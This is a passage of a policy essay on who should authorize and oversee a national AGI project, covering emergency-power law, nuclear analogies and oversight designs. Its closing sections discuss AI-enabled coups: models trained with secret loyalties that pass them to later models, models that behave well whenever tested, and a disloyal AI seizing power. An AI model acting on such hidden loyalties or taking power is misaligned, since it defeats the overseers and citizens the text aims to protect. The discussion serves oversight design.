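A bigger problem with the nuclear model is that an American president can order a strike alone, while Harris and Harris want to make sure that no single person can use superintelligence unchecked. The codes and paired keys stop a rogue officer from launching, but they help a president's order get through. Copying them would protect an AI project well against its junior staff but poorly against its head.

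The simpler proposals may be more useful. Overseers would talk directly and constantly with researchers instead of relying on managers' accounts, and staff would have a duty to report problems. The project would have to be able to halt if there was a serious theft, the AI looked too hard to control, or oversight was failing.

Three of their practical findings also affect who should authorize a project:

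- Everyone they asked agreed that China would notice the project from the start, because nobody can hide that much electricity use. This removes much of the reason for concealing the project's existence from Congress, though not for concealing its methods.
- They expect it to cost well over $300 billion a year, and would let private investors earn returns on some of the results. For the government's share they recommend money that does not lapse at the end of the year. As they acknowledge, Congress would lose some of its power over the budget.
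- They think the project must carry out offensive operations against rival projects from the first day. A president who approved it would therefore also be approving sabotage of a nuclear-armed state, which surely needs a decision of its own.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to have a national project, but she proposes the most precise checks. Congress would create a civilian board of experts in AI risk, modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board has up to five members, no more than three from one party, all confirmed by the Senate. The Department of Energy can reject its advice, whereas her board's decisions would be binding. A supermajority would have to approve each new stage, such as starting a large training run or using a new model inside the project, so a minority could stop the work.

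In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, an emergency pause would go through a duty officer, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A technician who stopped a training run might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. She thinks pauses are likely, because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a much more advanced system is safe.

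The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb had nothing like the board's powers. But the board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, so it would not assess whether the rival was still a threat. Creating the board would also require an act of Congress. A president in a hurry could start the project without one, and the board would be set up late or not at all.

### Shareholders or allied governments

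Bostrom would separate the power to stop AGI development from the power to take it over. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, with the shares that carry more votes reserved for citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI. The host government could block a dangerous product or shut down development until a company met its safety standards, but it would promise in laws and treaties not to nationalize the company. Some of the data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host government broke that promise.

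In response to people who call nationalization more democratic, Bostrom argues that an American project would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares a national project with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in a national project, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

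Bostrom's argument needs a larger gap between these figures, and both show extreme inequality. Comparing them also equates a financial stake with political control. Many Americans with no savings can vote against the government that runs a national project, but they would have almost no say in his company. He is more convincing when he says that foreign investors would have a little less reason to race against or sabotage a project they partly owned.

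Forethought goes further and would give foreign governments votes. Its model is Intelsat, the organization that several countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would have votes.

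Most questions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold by itself. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough. The United States could block any major decision alone, but to pass one it would need the support of nearly all the other founders, or of some members who aren't founders.

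The draft treaty does not list continuing to train a model among the major decisions, although two thirds of the votes would have to approve the project's safety policy. The physical safeguards are stronger. Half the computing would be outside the United States, and all the founding governments would have access to kill switches. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. The partners would therefore hold something the Americans needed, whereas the requirement for Britain's consent to using the atomic bomb existed only on paper and did not slow anything down.

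Forethought presents the design as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Its plan to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt looks risky. The larger runs are meant to put the project far enough ahead that it could slow down later. They would also bring AGI sooner, and would make the world safer only if the members did then slow down.

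### Whether a decisive lead is possible, and whether China is close

The argument that a race justifies a state project usually has four premises: that a decisive lead is possible, that a rival is close, that private companies cannot secure their work, and that the state would be safer.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a military conflict, because AI would soon automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year. Nobody can rule this out, but the leader would also have to turn its research into working weapons and defences before the other side caught up or stole the research. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

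The evidence that a rival was close was thin in 2024. The commission wrote that the two countries were "neck and neck", as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. But the commission added in the same sentence that the leader varies by technology, so its judgement is about emerging technologies in general and provides little evidence about AGI.

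China has far more electricity for training AI than the United States but is short of advanced chips. In 2025 Harris and Harris reported that the head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek saw American export controls on AI hardware as the main limit on Chinese progress. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei were starting to make up the shortfall, but as long as it lasts, China is unlikely to pull ahead by sheer scale.

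Chinese models are closer to American ones than this shortage would suggest. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's best released model on a wide range of tests. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and trail the best American models by some months. Companies in both countries keep some models private, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

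A plausible reading is that Chinese laboratories are good at following but less able to overtake. This creates a tension between the first two premises. An American lead may not last long enough to be decisive if China can follow within months, but there is less of an emergency if China is far behind. Aschenbrenner can answer that even a short lead would be enough during a sudden burst of progress, but his argument then depends heavily on a burst that nobody can predict the timing of.

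A short lead also leaves little time for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose leaders wonder whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous warning signs. If China is 90 days behind, as some estimate, that delay would use up the whole lead.

### Whether companies can keep secrets, and whether a state would be safer

Harris and Harris claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher repeated a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Many of these sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the stronger claims. In one public case, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organization RAND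 that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

The premise is probably true, but it supports government help with security, which does not require a government project. Harris and Harris want much better security even if there is no national project. Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs passed on atomic bomb secrets while working at Los Alamos, and Edward Snowden took NSA secrets while working as a contractor.

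Tighter security can also mean losing talented researchers. Harris and Harris note that a large share of researchers at the American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and regard this as a serious risk. The National Interest (2025) instead argues that the bomb project of the 1940s succeeded because of decades of open science, which had attracted scientists from abroad and built close cooperation with Britain. A project that sent its foreign researchers away might be more secure but slower.

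A state-run project could be safer in some ways. Competing companies are tempted to relax their safeguards when a rival relaxes its own, and a single project could set one standard for pausing. A government could also fund AI control research that brings in no revenue. But a national project would replace a race between companies with a race between states, whose leaders may find it harder to stop. Most of the specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day and would limit its role to supervision. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would be competent either, but prefers it because he trusts the companies less.

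Together, the premises make a good case for the state to guard the laboratories, test their models and have the power to stop them, but a weaker case for it to build AGI itself, particularly in a hurry.

### The trouble with the nuclear comparison

Nearly all these proposals draw on nuclear history, and so do officials. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons accepts that the comparison shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when someone launches it, whereas a company that releases a model gives it to huge numbers of people, some of whom may later use it to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. A launch procedure is a poor guide to preventing that. Gibbons wants policy to give the government time to deal with such threats, which is nearly the opposite of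 a crash project.

The historian Adam Tooze argues in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026) that comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project makes the situation look better than it is. In his view, Los Alamos sounds solemn and reassuring, so the comparison suggests that a responsible authority is already in charge. He says AI instead came out of private companies, from the same technical and commercial thinking as search engines and advertising algorithms.

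Supporters of a race also tend to leave out that Germany decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. Hitler made that decision in June 1942, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts, because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and Germany needed its workers and materials elsewhere. Roosevelt approved the Army's takeover of the American project the same month. The Americans had no way of knowing this, and their fear was reasonable, but Germany's decision matters to anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a model for racing China.

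The space programme might be a better model for people who want elected governments to lead the development of AGI. President Kennedy publicly asked Congress to fund a moon landing, and Congress voted on NASA's budget every year in full view of the Soviet Union. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for about twenty months, despite the race with the Soviet Union, and Congress held hearings on the causes. An AGI project would need to keep more secret, but its managers could still publish its goals, as the vaccine programme's managers did, and explain any halt.

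### Nationalize the companies, or refuse to race

Some people want public control for reasons unrelated to China. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder version, a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, worth about $7 trillion. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that this is bad policy and that AI companies are a poor fit for the kind of fund that Norway and Alaska have.

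The democratic complaint is strong, but nationalization would put the companies under the executive branch. Voters would gain real influence only if Congress and the public could see what the executive branch was doing, so running the project in secret would defeat the democratic purpose of nationalizing it. Sanders's stake would give the public a share of the profits and perhaps some votes, without requiring a single project or secrecy.

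The opposite worry is that centralization is dangerous. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. Forethought tentatively favours an international project, but counts abuse of power and slower innovation among the drawbacks of centralizing compared with relying on well-regulated companies. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI might also be able to use it to escape the controls on them. Competing companies provide some protection against this because no one can direct them all with a single order. The protection is weaker if one company gets far ahead, or if all of them depend on the government's goodwill.

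Others hold that nobody should authorize such a race. A writer in Common Dreams urges people to "abandon the illusion that safety lies in outpacing our rivals". Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, wants the United States and China to treat AI safety as a shared priority. He made the argument days before President Trump was due to discuss AI with President Xi Jinping at the White House. This position makes sense if the main danger is losing control of AI, because an uncontrolled American system would threaten Americans as much as a Chinese one.

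If both sides agreed to stop, one might continue in secret. In 2025, none of the national security professionals whom Harris and Harris consulted took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and Harris and Harris would accept an agreement only if each side could verify it without trusting the other. Verification tools, such as chips that report how they are being used, were still years away. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a national laboratory develop them outside the secret project so that foreign scientists could take part. A government could begin that work now, before deciding whether to race.

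## Rules for granting, renewing and ending emergency authority

Most plans for an AGI project focus on who would run it. Legal scholars have long studied the broader problem of how a free government can give someone exceptional power in an emergency and get it back afterwards. The main modern designs come from the debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They address terrorism and detention, so they need some adjustment to fit a race to build AI.

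### Rome's six months

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the Roman Republic's special office for emergencies, the dictatorship. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so the consuls had good reason to resist handing over power unless the danger was real. The dictator held office for at most six months, and nobody could renew the term. He had the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. The Romans named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed past the end of his term.

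Rome's six-month limit on dictatorships did not last. In 82 BC the general Sulla, who had just won a civil war, became dictator with no time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. In defense of the Roman rules, neither man came to power through the old procedure, and no rule about appointments will stop someone whose army already holds the capital. But this means the limit had always depended on soldiers who would not follow a dictator against the Senate.

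Ackerman has a different objection. Roman consuls changed every year anyway, whereas modern countries choose experienced politicians to lead them, and it would be odd to replace a Winston Churchill at the worst moment. He is probably right, but a country could keep the useful part of the Roman rule without replacing its leader. For example, the president could command a crash project while somebody else decided whether there was an emergency. The American arrangement of 2026 is nearly the opposite, since the director of national intelligence both assesses foreign threats and coordinates the government's response on AI.

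### Rising majorities

Ackerman's design would let the executive act alone only until the legislature could meet and consider the matter, for at most a week if it was in session and two weeks if not. The state of emergency would then lapse unless a majority approved it. The first approval would last two or three months. Extending it by two months would need 60% of the votes, the next two months would need 70%, and every later extension would need 80%. He calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". In The American Prospect he wrote that he was not committed to the exact figures.

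Under current American law, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one house of Congress. At the escalator's highest threshold, just over a fifth of one house could end it. Letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day would not reset the threshold to a bare majority, because the threshold would fall only in steps, over as many months as it took to rise.

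The later votes should also give presidents a reason to use their powers mildly from the start, because they will need the opposition's support in four months. Members of Congress who are uneasy about an emergency can vote for it at first, when it would pass anyway, and oppose it later without seeming weak.

South Africa adopted a simpler version after apartheid. A simple majority of its National Assembly can approve an emergency for the first few months, but each later extension needs 60%. Ackerman points out that this achieves little if one party is dominant. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties.

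Legislators also need to know what they are voting on, so Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. In the United States, the opposition would be the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress. It would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would choose the one it found least offensive. The government would have to give these committees all its documents immediately. Before each vote they would report to their colleagues, in secret session if necessary, and they would decide how much to tell the public. The four members of Congress whom the White House first briefed on warrantless surveillance in 2001 had far less freedom to share what they learned.

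The biggest difficulty for AI is deciding what should trigger an emergency. Ackerman would allow one only after an attack. A rival that is about to automate AI research has not attacked anyone, and by the time it did visible harm, a response might come too late. Ackerman requires an attack because people can see for themselves that it has happened. Security services always describe threats as serious and have no incentive to be reassuring. Because their reports are also secret, a president could find one to justify an emergency at almost any time.

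Both points are sound, but the balance between them may be different for AI. A country can recover from a terrorist attack it failed to prevent, but it might not recover from losing control of advanced AI. Ackerman accepts that different emergencies need different rules. He praises a Canadian law that requires Parliament's approval to renew emergencies over threats to public order every 30 days, international emergencies every 60 days and war emergencies every 120 days. A legislature could write separate rules for AI that did not require an attack, but they would need another trigger that a president could not easily manufacture, such as a finding by people outside the executive who had seen the raw evidence.

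A small minority could also end a project the country needed, or demand favours for its votes. Ackerman replies that an overwhelming majority could always extend the emergency, and he criticizes Poland's constitution for ending one after a single extension, whatever the circumstances. In a divided Congress, 80% may be impossible to get even in a genuine emergency. But that threshold would apply only after six or seven months. By then Congress would have had time to hold hearings and pass an ordinary law for the project, which would need only the usual votes and the president's signature.

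### Breaking the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, assumes that frightened governments will do whatever they think necessary. If lawyers stretch the law to permit it, the stretched law remains after the danger has gone. Gross would keep the law strict and accept that an official may occasionally have to break it. The official must then admit this publicly and explain why, and the public or its representatives decide whether to ratify the act. They can do so by passing a law to protect the official, by not prosecuting, or by re-electing whoever gave the order. If they refuse, the official may face lawsuits, criminal charges or impeachment.

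His best example is Captain George Little. During hostilities with France around 1800, Congress let the president order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships coming from them. Little captured a Danish-flagged ship leaving a French port, and the Supreme Court held in 1804 that the president's order could not make the seizure legal. Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him three years later, but he could not have counted on that. A judge fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for defying a court in New Orleans in 1815, and Congress took 29 years to repay him.

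Gross thinks this uncertainty would deter officials unless the stakes were very high. It would also let judges enforce people's rights fully, without fearing that a strict ruling would leave the country defenceless.

The model's obvious weakness is that an official willing to break one law for the country's sake may also break the rule about disclosure. Gross mentions this objection in a footnote. He expects officials in countries with old and respected constitutions to feel uneasy about acting illegally, and the public to be hard on them. That does not help with acts hidden from the public, such as the warrantless surveillance that President Bush kept secret for four years. A defender of the model could add that officials who hide what they did cannot get it ratified, and so remain at risk for years.

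The risk has become too small for this to be a good reply. Gross acknowledges that the American government now almost always pays the damages when a court finds an official personally liable. Presidents can pardon their subordinates for federal crimes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. An American president who took over a laboratory illegally would risk much less than Captain Little did.

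Ratification also comes after the act, which matters more for AI than for a captured ship. Congress could return the ship or pay for it, but if Congress refused to ratify an illegal AI project, the government would still have the model.

### Trusting the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think critics of emergency power worry too much. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they criticize the view that courts should apply the Constitution just as strictly in an emergency as at other times. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that the government should have wide latitude to adjust both policy and liberties. They think judges should accept any security measure that has some rational basis, which in practice would mean accepting nearly all of them.

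Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, gives the main reasons for deferring to the executive. Like Hamilton, he argues that the executive can decide quickly and keep secrets. He adds that it commands people trained to deal with threats, an expertise that Congress and the courts lack. Presidents also want voters' approval, and voters can see the "output" of security policy, which is whether terrorists succeed in killing people, even if a president hides the "inputs". Posner does not want to free the executive from all limits, and many defenders of deference only wanted to give the government the benefit of the doubt for a while.

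In a passage Posner quotes, the law professor Stephen Holmes answered with a story about his daughter in an emergency room. She needed a blood transfusion at once. One nurse read the blood type aloud from the bag and another read it from the chart, then they swapped and did it again. They followed this routine despite the urgency because people in a hurry sometimes give the wrong blood. Holmes concluded that rules improve decisions in a crisis as well as preventing abuse.

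Posner replies that medical routines sum up experience of thousands of similar cases, whereas the emergencies that call for deference are unusual, so a president facing one needs the freedom to weigh everything that matters. He is right that nobody could write a detailed rulebook for crash AI projects, since nobody has run one. But the mistakes leaders make in such emergencies are more familiar than the emergencies themselves. American leaders misjudged a rival's progress in the 1940s and again over the missile gap, and a second person can check the evidence without any experience of AGI.

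David Cole (2008), in *No Reason to Believe*, objects that the executive's expertise is partial. Because the country relies on the executive for security, it will tend to give too little weight to liberty, so judges should check the balance. Supporters of deference can answer that judges know too little about the threat to weigh it either. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes a middle position in which courts would defer unless they had reason to believe that officials were lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it, in which case they would examine the facts. That might have worked for the border wall, where much of the evidence was public. But if the claim of an emergency rested on a secret report about a foreign laboratory, a judge would rarely have reason to be suspicious.

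The case for deferring to the executive is weaker for AI than for terrorism. Companies hold much of the expertise that Posner attributes to the executive. His argument about outputs also fails, because voters could not tell whether a project had averted a danger or responded to a false alarm.

### A warning of 90 days

In a hypothetical emergency, intelligence officers tell the president that a foreign laboratory is 90 days from automating AI research. The president wants to pool the computing capacity of three American companies, but one refuses. Congress is in session, and no existing statute clearly allows the takeover. The table shows what each design would require. The Roman column assumes a modern version in which the president names a separate commander for the project.

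| Day | Roman rule | Ackerman | Gross | Posner and Vermeule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Senate asks for a commander, and the president names someone else to the post | Nothing without an attack; if Congress had dropped that condition, the president could act alone for a week | The president takes the computers, admits that this is illegal and explains why | The president takes the computers and may keep the evidence secret |
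| 14 | The commander runs the pool, with money that Congress controls | The pool has ended unless both houses approved it by day 7; the opposition's committees are reading the files | A court applies the ordinary law to the company's lawsuit while Congress considers whether to ratify | Judges accept the takeover if it has a rational basis |
| 60 | No vote | The committees prepare their report; a vote needing 60% is about a week away | Officials remain liable if Congress has not ratified | No fixed review |
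| 120 | The commander has about two months left and cannot stay longer | A vote needing 70% is about a week away, which means 305 representatives and 70 senators if everyone votes | Officials remain liable, but nothing ends the pool automatically | No fixed review |

Apart from the condition about an attack, all the designs would let someone act within days, so speed is a weak reason to choose one over another. They differ much more by day 14 than on the first day, because by then the president would have needed a vote under the escalator and probably nothing under the deferential view.

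None of the designs ties a review to day 90, when the prediction used to justify the emergency authority would come true or fail. Under the escalator, Congress would vote around day 67 and not again until around day 128. By then, intelligence officers might be saying that the rival was still 60 days away. Congress could require the president to state in writing on day 1 what the rival was expected to achieve, by what date, and what would show that the estimate was wrong. It could then schedule a vote for that date.

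Fixed renewal dates may also suit AI poorly, because a project can change a great deal in two months. Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical staff report to a project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown by a set multiple. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A legislature could use similar triggers for its votes, so that a faster project would need a new vote sooner. But hundreds of legislators could not sensibly vote on technical results every few weeks, so they would probably vote only on the largest steps and leave the rest to an expert board.

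Ackerman's compensation proposal would be worth copying. He wants the government to pay innocent people it detains in an emergency out of the budget of the officials who hold them, which would give those officials a reason to release people sooner. If a crash project had to pay the three companies market rates out of its own budget, its managers would have a similar reason to return computers they were not using.

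But returning the computers would not undo the project, because the government could keep any model it had copied or trained on them. An emergency law for AI would therefore have to cover those models as well as the emergency powers. It might require officials to delete the models, or to lock them so that nobody could use them without Congress's approval.

### How often the alarm would be right

A short wait can be worthwhile even if the warning comes from a good source, as a rough calculation shows. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a government faces 1,000 situations in which a rival might be about to gain a decisive lead in AI, and the danger is real in 10% of them. Its intelligence services raise the alarm in 90% of the real cases and 20% of the others.

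| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No emergency | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 alarms, 90 are right, or one in three. The services are quite accurate, but most alarms are false because harmless situations far outnumber dangerous ones.

Suppose the emergency has a one-in-three chance of being real, and a short wait would show whether it is. Let D be the harm from the delay if the emergency is real, and M the harm from launching a crash project by mistake. The expected harm is ⅔ × M from launching at once and ⅓ × D from waiting, so waiting is better unless D is more than twice M. More generally, if p is the chance that the emergency is real, waiting is better as long as D is less than M × (1 − p) ÷ p.

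The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. If only 1% of such situations were real, an alarm would be right one time in 23, and delay would have to be more than 22 times as harmful as a mistaken launch to justify going ahead at once. If a second source had the same error rates, both sources would raise the alarm in 81 of the 100 real cases and 36 of the 900 others, so a confirmed alarm would be right about 69% of the time. Waiting longer would then make sense only if delay were less than about 44% as harmful as a mistaken launch. This works only if the sources are independent, which two agencies reading the same intercepted message are not.

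Delay does more harm when progress is fast. If automated research could fit ten years of progress into one, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, a two-week delay at the critical time would lose about as much progress as 20 ordinary weeks produce. Irreversible harm can increase either D or M. Permanent domination by a rival would make D enormous, but a war or an uncontrollable AI system resulting from an unnecessary race would do the same to M. Someone who counts only one of these disasters will get a clear but misleading answer. If both are possible, people have to argue about how likely each one is.

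In the imagined case, two weeks of checking would take about a sixth of the 90 days. The president could avoid losing most of that time by immediately taking easily reversed steps, such as reserving computers and improving security at the laboratories. Copying the companies' models, starting a very large training run and sabotaging the rival could wait for the result of the check.

The weakest assumption is that a short wait would reveal the truth. In 1949 scientists could confirm the Soviet atomic test within weeks because it had left radioactive dust in the air. A software breakthrough leaves no comparable evidence, so after two weeks the president might know little more than before. In that case, the president would still have to compare the risks of acting and not acting without the information the wait was meant to provide.

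### When leaders need fewer people

All four designs assume that an order needs people to carry it out. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this may stop being true. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work, and its developers could train it to obey one person. A small group could then take power, or an elected leader could refuse to give it up, without persuading many people to help.

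The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of state might openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the head of state. Someone involved in developing a model might give it a secret loyalty, which it could pass on when it helped build later models. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A secret crash project would make all three easier, because it would put the most capable AI in the hands of a small group and give them a patriotic reason to remove its usual restrictions.

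Several checks that worked in the past would weaken if AI systems replaced the people involved. The threats to resign in March 2004 mattered because President Bush needed the people who made them. Leaks require someone who knows the secret and disapproves of it. Officials' caution can also be a check. In 1945 Air Force commanders asked for a written order before dropping the atomic bomb, apparently to avoid responsibility, and so left a record of who had decided what. An AI system might have no such wish to protect itself.

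Other checks depend less on staff. Congress could still refuse money, and companies or allied governments could switch off computers they hold. Courts depend partly on staff, because a judge can rule against the president but relies on officials to obey the ruling.

Staff have restrained their leaders less than people might assume. Nearly all the scientists at Los Alamos stayed after the German threat had gone, and in 2004 the NSA continued its surveillance program without the Justice Department's approval. But people are more likely to refuse extreme orders, such as firing on a crowd or stopping an election, and these orders matter most in a coup.

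A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. A disloyal AI could then very easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a sensible leader, but one about to lose office might take the chance, putting everyone else in even greater danger.

The argument also affects the debate about deference. Posner thinks it a "fatal assumption" that a president's own subordinates can bind the president against his perceived interest. Posner seems to overstate this, since Bush gave way on part of the surveillance programme in 2004, but he would be right about subordinates built to obey.

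### Substitutes for people who can refuse

One proposed substitute is to require several people's consent before anyone uses AI for the most sensitive purposes, such as spying on citizens, attacking computer networks or changing whom the AI obeys. These people might all work for the president, who could replace anyone who refused, so at least one would have to be outside the president's control. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, a committee of Congress probably could not have a veto of its own, but a judge might, just as judges can already refuse surveillance warrants. The group might also be too slow in a real attack. Congress could limit this risk by keeping the list of uses short and letting any one member of the group order a halt.

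Auditors could look for secret loyalties in a model and inspect records of the instructions people had given it. Finding secret loyalties is much harder, because a model might behave well whenever it was tested, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that it has no hidden loyalty. Auditors who relied on another AI for help would have to trust that one too. The records are more promising, because an auditor does not need to understand how a model works to see that someone told it to follow opposition politicians. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends creating a special internal audit team and separating the people who estimate a project's risks from those who manage them. This would prevent managers from judging their own work, but both teams would still belong to the project, so outsiders would need copies of the records as well.

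Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders. But somebody has to decide what is illegal, and in 2001 a single government lawyer declared the surveillance programme lawful. A model that accepted such opinions would refuse very little. If it relied on its own judgement, it could overrule an elected president, and many people would see this as the loss of control they feared. Anyone with the model's weights might also be able to train the refusals out. Limiting refusals to a short list of clear cases, such as helping to cancel an election or hiding instructions from auditors, would avoid some of these problems. Developers could also limit the model's response to stopping work and reporting the order, without acting against the person who gave it.

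Such a model could fit Gross's design quite well, though it might seem to rule out the rare, justified illegal acts that he wants to allow. He relies on officials who fear prosecution and hope for forgiveness, and an AI system does neither. If the system refused, a named person would have to carry out the illegal act and would then answer for it.

The last substitute is a group of legislators with security clearances and their own technical staff, who could read the records and question the researchers. The intelligence committees already handle comparable secrets, which weakens the usual objection that more people would mean more leaks. A more serious problem is that overseers may become enthusiasts for the project. In 1950 the congressional committee on atomic energy had excellent access to secrets and used it to press for more weapons. Giving the opposition party control of the group,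 as Ackerman proposes, would help if the parties disagreed, but both may want to look tough on a foreign rival. Some of the technical staff would therefore need to be assigned to challenge the evidence for the race.

Legislators would also depend on what researchers told them. Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff object to a decision through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve the objection. For urgent dangers, she suggests a channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her channel would carry warnings to the project's board and to nominated officials in the executive branch, but Congress could require copies for its overseers.

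Anonymity would offer little protection in a small secret team, because managers could often guess who had complained. If AI took over most of the research, there might be hardly anyone left to complain. A legislature could require the project to keep a minimum number of human researchers with full access to its models, even if they slowed the work down.
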